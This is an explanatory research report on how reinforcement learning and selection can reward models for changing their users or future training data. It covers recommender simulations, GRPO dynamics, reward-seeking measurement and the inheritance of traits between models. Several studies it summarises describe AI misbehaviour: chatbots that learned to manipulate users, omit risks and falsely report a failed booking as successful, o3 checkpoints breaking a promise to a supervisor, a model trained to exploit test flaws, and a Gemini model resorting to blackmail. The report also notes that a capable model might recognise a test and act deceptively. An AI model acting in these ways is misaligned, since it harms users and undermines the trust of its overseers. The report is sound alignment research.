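Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* proposes a similar reinforcement learning experiment, in which the environment would contain a side channel that lets an agent increase its reward in the next episode. Researchers would measure how much the agent used the channel, then repeat the measurement with several forms of population-based training. Hubinger also wrote code to replicate parts of the prisoner's dilemma test.

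*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the researchers behind the 2020 paper, considers how to apply the test to language models. A model is consequence-blind if it does not choose its outputs for their effects on the world. The post argues that a model trained on text should be consequence-blind, but that it might instead learn to pursue goals or imitate people who do.

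The unit tests evaluate learning algorithms, so they are hard to apply to a language model that has already finished most of its training. Describing the game in a prompt would give results that depend on the wording. The post instead recommends fine-tuning the model with myopic reinforcement learning in the prisoner's dilemma and checking whether it keeps cooperating. According to the post, persistent cooperation would be fairly strong evidence that the model is malign, and developers should investigate further before deploying it.

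A commenter objected that the model might cooperate because it was imitating a far-sighted agent, and that researchers have no good way to distinguish this from the model's own behaviour. The reply suggested using material far from the training data, such as an invented language. Another problem, raised in the post itself, is that a capable model might recognise the test and behave deceptively, particularly since its training data probably include the paper that describes it.

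Slow learning could also look like failure, because REINFORCE barely changes a policy that almost never tries the better action. A model that almost always cooperated at first could therefore keep cooperating through a long period of myopic training. To rule this out, researchers would need to check how often the model tried defecting during fine-tuning and whether those trials made defection more likely.

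## A simulated news recommender that changed its users

In the unit tests, a learner does little besides accept or refuse one trade between present and future performance. In a third experiment, Krueger and colleagues also gave it a useful task, predicting which news article each user will click. The articles users see change them, so accuracy can rise either because the recommender predicts better or because its users become easier to predict.

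### How the users change

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty g(x), which determines how often users of that type visit, and an interest W(x, y) in each article type y. At every step, the program draws one user, with probabilities given by a softmax of the loyalties. The recommender sees the user's type and puts one article, a, in the top position. The user clicks on an article drawn from a softmax of that type's interests. Then the loyalty and the interest change:

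g(x) ← g(x) + 0.03 W(x, a)

W(x, a) ← W(x, a) + 0.003

The program also rescales the type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1.

The first rule represents self-selection, in which people return more often to a site that shows them what they like. If a type's interest in the articles it sees is 0.5, each visit adds 0.015 to its loyalty, and after 100 visits it is about 4.5 times as common relative to a type that never visited. Frequent visitors gain loyalty fastest, so small early differences grow. After a few hundred steps, a single type typically made up the whole user base.

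The second rule represents the illusory truth effect, the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. Krueger and colleagues assume that seeing an article also increases interest in similar ones. If a user type starts with ten equal interests of 0.32 and sees the same kind of article 300 times, its interest in that kind rises to about 0.84 and its other nine interests fall to about 0.18.

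The recommender is a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, fit to the observed clicks by gradient descent. It samples the top article according to its predicted click probabilities. Training follows a fixed-data gradient, so it does not reward a recommendation for its effect on later users.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using matched random seeds. Each trial had 20 learners, each with its own copy of the user population, and all copies started identical. Every ten steps, population-based training copied the most accurate learners over the least accurate, without changing their settings.

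The program cannot have run exactly the published equations. A softmax of ten interests whose squares add up to 1 is always fairly even, so no recommender could predict more than about 24 per cent of clicks, but the reported accuracies go above 60 per cent. Perhaps the program scaled up the interests before applying the softmax, or measured accuracy differently.

### Two measures of shift

To measure how far a type's interests have moved, Krueger and colleagues use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the initial and current lists of interests. It is zero if the interests keep their proportions, and about 0.22 in the example of 300 identical articles. For the user base, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence

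Σₓ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x))

where p₀(x) and p(x) are the initial and current shares of type x. With ten equally common types, this starts at zero and reaches log 10, about 2.3, when only one type remains.

Neither measure shows whether users have become easier or harder to predict. Interests can end up the same cosine distance from where they started whether they narrow or even out.

Users' interests also shift somewhat in every run, because interest in the top article rises no matter why the recommender chose it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) ran a version of the same simulation with 100 random seeds and found that even random recommendations changed users' interests. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing each type of user the same favourite topic. The question is therefore whether selection adds to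 the shift that accurate recommendations already cause.

### Faster learning or a revealed incentive

With selection, accuracy rose faster and further. The user base and users' interests also shifted faster, and interests changed more in total. To account for the difference in accuracy, Krueger and colleagues also plotted shift against accuracy. Below 60 per cent accuracy, learners under selection had caused less shift than learners without it, but above 60 per cent they had caused more. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals.

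Matching learners by accuracy does not fully separate skill from influence, however. Accuracy rises when users become more predictable, so two equally accurate learners may differ in skill. Shift also accumulates over time. A learner that reaches 80 per cent accuracy early and stays there keeps changing its users, and all those later steps count toward the average shift at 80 per cent. Selection brings learners to high accuracy sooner, so it could increase the average shift there even if it only sped up learning.

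A better test is to change the selection criterion and keep the rest of training the same. Farquhar and colleagues did this by scoring each recommender, at selection time, on hypothetical users whose interests it had not influenced. In one version, these users kept their initial interests. In another, they had the interests that would have developed under random recommendations. In a third, each user type's interest in its favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

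All three versions changed users' interests less than ordinary selection did, at similar accuracy. Faster learning cannot easily explain that difference, so part of the extra shift under ordinary selection probably came from selecting recommenders that influenced their users. The user base shifted as much as before, which Farquhar and colleagues intended because they consider it acceptable for a recommender to win loyalty through good service. Users' interests also still changed considerably, since removing the incentive does not alter how users respond to what they see.

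The original result also depends on the chosen rates. Krueger and colleagues report the same general pattern as long as the user types start out about equally common and loyalty changes faster than interests. They conjecture that selection can exploit the incentive only if interests change smoothly, because the recommender has to revise its predictions when interests change. They call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. It can show that selecting for accuracy may strengthen an existing shift, but it doesn't estimate how large this effect would be on a real platform.

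### Why context swapping failed

Context swapping, which moves every learner to another copy of the environment after each step, had nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the unit tests. In the news simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the rate or extent of the shift under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning.

The copies in the unit tests remain interchangeable because each carries over only the effect of the last action. But each copy of the news simulation stores ten loyalties and a hundred interests, which reflect everything its users have seen, so twenty populations that start identical diverge. The best article for a user type in one population may be wrong for the same type in another, and the recommender receives only the type.

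Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping slowed both learning and the change in interests at first, but later had the opposite effect. Training on many populations kept the network from overfitting to one, so its accuracy improved, and the more accurate recommender changed users' interests more. They add that learners eventually return to populations they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

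### When the response falls inside the scored episode

A recommender that trains on long-term engagement can learn the value of changing its users without an outer loop. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares such a recommender with a myopic one. In its simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and items that match that direction more closely produce more engagement. Users start with preferences near 130 degrees and gradually adopt ones that they expect the recommender to satisfy. They choose most consistently when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from users with those preferences.

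Each run lasts ten steps. The myopic recommender trains on engagement at the current step, and the long-horizon one on the total. Carroll and colleagues also calculated how much engagement the same items would have produced if users had kept their initial preferences, or had developed the preferences they would have under random recommendations. The penalised recommenders add these two scores to their reward:

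| Recommender | Actual engagement | Under initial preferences | Under preferences from random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon training produced the most engagement, but mostly by moving users to preferences that were easier to satisfy. The items it led them to had no value under their original preferences. The myopic recommender also moved users toward those easier preferences, but less strongly. Adding the penalty to long-horizon training reduced engagement somewhat and kept users much closer to both reference points. The penalty also raised the myopic recommender's total engagement, which is possible because myopic training does not maximise that total.

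These scores are more informative than a cosine distance because they show whether a change in preferences matters to the user. A company would have to estimate them because it cannot observe preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues estimated them with a user model trained on 7,500 recorded runs, and the penalised recommender still had a much higher total across the three scores. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which long-horizon training would lead the recommender to act on the incentive, and that real users may change differently.

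Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran similar experiments with chatbots. They repeatedly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, on conversations that received especially high or low ratings from simulated users. In three of their four settings, the model mostly learned to exploit users as they were. It agreed with extreme political views, encouraged harmful habits that users wanted to continue, and claimed that a failed booking had succeeded.

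The fourth setting is closer to the recommender simulations. A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then decides and continues the conversation. The researchers arranged for users who tried it to have a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users tried the harmful activity. The decision and the later rating belong to the same two-turn conversation, so training credited the earlier advice with the higher rating.

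In another test, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and behaved normally with everyone else. A measure that averages over all users, like those in the news simulation, could easily miss a change that affects one user in fifty.

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to a weak optimiser. With a longer horizon, more ways of influencing the user can increase total reward, but the optimiser still has to find them.

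Simulated users may also respond differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users and models made each other more sycophantic as a conversation went on, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at the next turn. Simulations may therefore misrepresent how influence builds up over a long conversation, even if they are realistic for a single reply.

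### Evidence from real users

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested whether a deployed recommender changes people. In 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 participants completed the study. Among people who had used the chronological feed before, switching to the algorithm made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts. Partisanship and hostility between the parties did not change significantly.

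Turning the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect, partly because people continued to follow accounts they had found through it. A test that only switches a recommender off can therefore miss its past influence, and a new version starts with users whom the old one has already changed. The experiment does not show that the algorithm's training favoured these changes, which could be a by-product, like the shift under random recommendations.

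The user base can also change without such an incentive. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats are more likely to choose Claude. Törnberg and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same language model on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and the other from an audience of 90 per cent Republicans. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the language model used. Some of this may be random variation between training runs, but the average difference matched the politics of the audience in all 15 runs.

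A further simulation combined both processes. The models attracted different audiences, learned from them, and grew more different, although training never rewarded a model for attracting users. Pooling the feedback from both audiences cut disagreement between the models from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent in a single test on a smaller model. However, pooling would not stop users from changing in response to all the models.

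Companies also train directly on live users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to produce responses that users would mark with a heart (a "Love reaction"). A separate model, trained on a million examples, estimated each response's probability of receiving a heart. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with a small weight on this estimate and by 28 per cent with a weight three times as large. Training too hard for hearts also made the chatbot add repetitive, affectionate farewells, presumably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation.

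This training scored each response separately, so it gave no credit for making a user more affectionate the next day. Decisions made outside the training run can still select for such effects. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to stay active, and they recommend using the estimated rate of these reactions to help decide which models to release. Choosing releases this way can act as an informal outer loop, like the month-long comparison of versions described in the previous section.

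OpenAI similarly tests candidate models on a small number of users before releasing them, and looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, according to its *Expanding on sycophancy*. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, and OpenAI suspected that this, combined with other changes, had made the model more sycophantic.

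OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change could discourage flattery that users later regret. But long-term satisfaction also depends on how the chatbot has changed its users, so training on it could create the same incentive to change them that Carroll and colleagues found with long-horizon engagement.

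## Reinforcement learning of language models

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Its developers then give it tasks such as mathematics problems and programming exercises, score its attempts automatically, and train it on the scores by reinforcement learning. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), this stage now generally uses more computing power than pretraining. Reinforcement learning updates can be exactly zero on tasks the model almost always fails, and they can change the model's behaviour even when the rewards are random.

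### Scoring responses against each other

The policy is the language model, and we can treat a whole response o to a prompt q as one action. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so log π(o | q) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. REINFORCE therefore reinforces every token in a successful response, including those that did not contribute to its success.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards R₁, …, R_G. Each response gets the advantage

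Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. If one of eight responses earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful response has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. The group mean acts as the baseline, so the program doesn't need a separate network to estimate values.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective, so that it is no longer the expected reward. Let p be the probability that the model solves a prompt. If all responses have the same length and the program takes one step per batch, the average update for that prompt is ∇p times a multiplier. For groups of eight, the multiplier is 1.86 at p = 0.5 and 2.47 at p = 0.05. Suppose a small change in the parameters would raise the success rate by 2 percentage points on a prompt with p = 0.5 and lower it by 1.8 points on one with p = 0.05. The change would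 increase the average reward, but GRPO's average update pushes the other way, because 2.47 × 1.8 is more than 1.86 × 2. Since each multiplier depends only on its own prompt's p, the update is still the gradient of an objective, unlike the discounted update earlier in the report.

The standard formula also divides each response's contribution by its length. Training therefore pushes down a wrong answer of 100 tokens ten times as strongly as one of 1,000 tokens, although both receive zero reward.

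The update credits a response only with its own reward, not with its effects on later prompts, the people who read it, or the models later trained on it.

### Clipping and the penalty for leaving the starting model

The full GRPO objective, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents it, is

J(θ) = E[(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ {min(κᵢₜÂᵢ, clip(κᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âᵢ) − βD(π ‖ π_ref)}]

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and κᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model generated the response. The clip function replaces values outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer endpoint. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π_ref, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning.

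The ratio κ starts at 1 and moves away from it if the program takes several steps on the same batch. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once κ exceeds 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage stops once κ falls below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, a token whose probability starts at 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but one that starts at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to reach 1.08.

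The divergence penalty changes where training ends. Suppose the objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence over whole responses. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(o | q) exp(R(o)/β)

This resembles the entropy-regularised optimum for softmax policies, except that the starting model replaces equal probabilities. If the starting model solves a task once in 10,000 tries and success earns a reward of 1, the best policy under this objective succeeds 69 per cent of the time at β = 0.1 and 1.5 per cent at β = 0.2. GRPO applies the penalty to each token and rescales the rewards, so these values of β would have different effects there.

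### When every attempt fails

If a model solves a task once in 10,000 tries, all eight attempts in a group will fail 99.92 per cent of the time. Every reward then equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero, and so is the reward-driven part of the update. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed, so this part of the update doesn't distinguish a task the model almost never solves from one it has mastered.

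Only about one group in 1,250 contains a success, so the expected update is very small but not zero, and the model is not at a stationary point. It is on a plateau like those in the small decision problems, except that nearly all the sampled updates carry no information about the task.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a related result before GRPO existed. They showed that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the rewards of the model's responses have a small standard deviation, even if the expected reward is far from optimal. The reason is visible in the policy gradient with the expected reward as the baseline:

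∇J = E[(R − J) ∇log π(o | q)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the length of this vector to at most the standard deviation of R times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π. If the reward is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.01 when it succeeds once in 10,000 tries.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation barely helps here. It can enlarge the update from a group with mixed rewards, but a group with identical rewards produces no update to enlarge. With groups of eight, the multiplier on ∇p rises only from 1.86 when the success rate is one in two to 2.65 when it is one in 10,000.

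Razin and colleagues found in experiments that small reward variation was common and made training extremely slow. The most promising remedy they tried was supervised fine-tuning on good responses before reinforcement learning, which was already standard practice. Developers still do this, and Lambert describes training on full reasoning traces as preparation for reinforcement learning. Training on easier tasks can also help a language model, though not a tabular policy, because it changes parameters the model also uses for hard tasks. This may raise the success rate on a hard task before the model has ever solved it in training.

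*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to reward models, networks trained to score responses. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two responses correctly. But a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to everything the language model usually writes. The paper proves that training can then be extremely slow, and that a less accurate reward model can do better if it spreads the scores more. The spread depends on which responses the language model tends to produce, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may work badly for another.

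### Gains from random rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve even when the rewards don't favor correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, random rewards by 21.4 points, and rewards for matching a wrong answer by 24.1 points. The random and wrong-answer rewards often failed to improve models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

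Without clipping, random rewards should have no average effect. An advantage that is independent of the response is as likely to strengthen a given response as to weaken it, so the expected update on a fresh batch is zero. Shao and colleagues traced the systematic effect to clipping. When a token's probability rises so far during the steps on one batch that κ exceeds 1.2, clipping removes the contributions that would raise it further but keeps those that lower it. When κ falls below 0.8, clipping removes the contributions that would lower the probability further but keeps those that raise it. Clipping can therefore push a token that started at 0.9 back up but never back down, because its κ cannot reach 1.2. Over many batches, this asymmetry favours whatever the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain.

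Training strengthened one habit in particular, which was reasoning by writing computer code without running it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of responses before training and in more than 90 per cent afterwards. Shao and colleagues noted that its answers were more often right when it did. Strengthening a model's existing habits can improve its score only if those habits lead to right answers, which would explain why other models did not benefit.

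*Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests instead that the strengthened behaviour was so accurate because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of the text of MATH-500 problems, the model reproduced the rest word for word in more than half the cases. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have been in its pretraining data, correct rewards gave steady improvement, but random and inverted rewards did not.

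These explanations are compatible, since clipping can account for a push toward likely responses and leaked problems can account for why those responses were correct. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, and warns that low entropy can accompany poor solutions. Its researchers believe their training problems did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data. That would rule out a leak of those problems, but the test problems could still have leaked.

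*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Its tests assume that the questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards were leaked, so the tests may show how the model's processing changed but provide little independent evidence that memorisation caused the gain.

### Traits that accompany reward

Habits can also spread because they tend to occur in responses that earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to track how the average value of a trait changes under selection.

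Let s(o) measure how strongly a response shows some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and let T be the model's average s. An update multiplies the probability of each response by ω(o), the ratio of its new to its old probability. The average of ω under the old model is 1, provided that the old model could produce every response the new one can. The new average of s is therefore E[ωs], and the change is

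ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose half of a model's responses show a trait, and 60 per cent of these are correct, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If an update multiplies the probability of each correct response by 1.1 and of each incorrect one by 0.9, the share of responses with the trait rises from 50 to 51 per cent. This happens whether the trait helps produce correct answers or just tends to appear alongside them.

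The full Price equation has another term, E[ωΔs], for changes in the trait score s of the same response. This term is zero if s depends only on the text, but it may be nonzero if s measures activity inside the network, because training can change how the network represents the trait.

Soubki and colleagues first tested a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. A hidden quality determined the reward, and a separate trait had no effect on it. The trait still became more common when they correlated it positively with quality, and less common when they correlated it negatively.

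They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and checked how much its answers followed the suggestion. The Price equation closely matched the measured changes over 100 updates.

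This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. The equation holds for any change in probabilities, so the experiment mainly confirms that a modest number of samples can estimate the equation's terms. Computing ω also requires the updated model, so the calculation can be used to explain a training step only after the step is complete. When the trait score is fixed, the covariance equals the entire change in the trait, so even a change caused by clipping under random rewards would count as hitchhiking. In the sycophancy experiment, unlike in the table, following suggestions that are usually right can itself raise the reward.

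### Sensitivity to beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking, a trait of particular concern, as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its responses, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a model that follows the developers' intentions behave identically and earn the same reward, so even an exact analysis of optimal policies cannot determine which one training will produce.

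To separate them, Højmark and colleagues change what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tune one copy of the model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. Another copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. If R is the share of responses in the first style, the measure is the log-odds gap

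Δ = logit R(grader prefers it, users do not) − logit R(users prefer it, grader does not)

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The opposing preference matters because, in early trials, documents that described only one authority's preference led models to infer that other authorities wanted the same thing. A model could then follow the grader's preference to please its users. The documents also avoid describing how AI models behave, because a model might imitate that behavior.

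Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each trained to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers suspect that this version had learned its role less well, and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

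They then applied the method to four saved checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader over each other authority grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but results were mixed on ordinary agentic coding and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

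A further experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The models broke the promise at these rates, from which the last column calculates the log-odds gap:

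| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after fine-tuning on documents about a grader that rewards finishing as it had before. Only the documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed the rate. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, possibly because both drew attention to honesty. The checkpoints differed in the same way on a test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

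Training that rewards cheating has a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Its average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

The o3 results come from a single training run, with no matching run without reinforcement learning for comparison. Later checkpoints might also absorb the documents better or reason for longer, but Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found none that accounted for the increase. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect some other goal.

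### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

When two strategies earn the same reward, the starting model strongly influences which one spreads. Suppose a softmax policy uses one successful strategy 60 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and fails the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.9, so their gradients are 0.06 and 0.03, and the more common strategy gains faster although neither is better. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls such effects "rich-get-richer" dynamics. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for responses within one strategy, in which responses with an above-average advantage gain probability while the rest lose it.

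By itself, this would favour whatever the model did before reinforcement learning, which might rarely include explicit reasoning about a grader. But *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, enough extra variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is rarer at the start.

A simpler calculation, separate from that model, shows why. Suppose each environment has its own local trick, and reward-seeking works in all of them. Each update in an environment multiplies the odds of both successful strategies there, relative to failure, by 1.01. The gain for reward-seeking carries over to every other environment, but the gain for the local trick does not. Reward-seeking starts out a thousandth as common as the local tricks, and training runs for 1,000 updates, divided equally among the environments:

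| Environments | Growth of each local trick's odds | Growth of reward-seeking's odds | Final ratio of reward-seeking to local trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000-fold | 21,000-fold | 0.001 |
| 2 | 145-fold | 21,000-fold | 0.14 |
| 10 | 2.7-fold | 21,000-fold | 7.7 |

The result depends on the strong assumptions that updates transfer fully between environments and that their size stays constant. In GRPO, reward-driven updates shrink as failures become rare. Honestly trying to do what the developers want also works in many environments, so the same argument could favour it as much as reward-seeking wherever the graders are accurate, though flawed graders would give reward-seeking the advantage.

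The o3 checkpoints fit the prediction but do not test it, because they differ in training length rather than task variety. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps on different numbers of environments and measure the grader gap in each copy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework is meant to let researchers test arguments of this kind quantitatively.

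### Checkpoints and successive models as an outer loop

Developers also choose which checkpoint to release or train further. The Price equation covers this choice too. If they keep one of n checkpoints, ω is n for that checkpoint and 0 for the others. Suppose 20 checkpoints vary independently, and their test scores and some trait are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. The checkpoint with the best score will on average have about 0.56 standard deviations more of the trait than a typical one. Choosing checkpoints can therefore make a trait more common even if no gradient step favoured it.

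Selecting checkpoints by their scores on a fixed test does not by itself reveal the kind of incentive that population-based training revealed in the unit tests, where an agent's cooperation improved its own later score. If every checkpoint answers the same questions, nothing a model did earlier can make them easier. Selection can still favour a model that recognises tests and behaves well only on them, but it does not reward a model for having shaped its future data. Selecting models by their results with returning users can reward this, as in the month-long comparison of versions described earlier.

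Models can also influence their successors' training data. Lambert describes training in many rounds, each using new responses written by a model and scored by a reward model or another language model. DeepSeek trained R1 with supervised learning on reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then supervised learning on selected responses, and then a final round of reinforcement learning. An earlier model, R1-Zero, supplied the initial reasoning behaviour.

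*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides evidence that traits pass between models in this way. It studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The model was often confused about the date and sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits came largely from the teacher model that wrote the training responses. Having a different teacher respond to certain small sets of prompts removed the traits, but leaving those prompts out of training did not. A third trait, negative emotion, depended less on the teacher.

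Inheritance is necessary but not sufficient for an outer loop of this kind. For example, a model might make small mistakes in conversations that later become training prompts. If each mistake lowers the reward by 0.1 now, and a response that corrects it in the next round earns an extra 0.3, ordinary reinforcement learning still penalises the mistake, because the later reward goes to a different response.

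If all candidate models train on a shared pool of these conversations, all of them can earn the extra 0.3, including those that made no mistakes. The careless ones still lose the 0.1, so selection works against them. But if each candidate trains only on conversations from its own predecessors, a careless line of models gains a net 0.2 over the two rounds. A developer who compared such lines by their reward in the latest round would favour the careless one. Context swapping made the same difference in the unit tests.

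By this argument, successive training could favour models that shape their successors' data, but the Gemini experiments support only the inheritance this requires. To test for selection, researchers could train several separate lines of models over many rounds, repeatedly keep the best, and compare the results with those from lines that swap conversations at random after each round.
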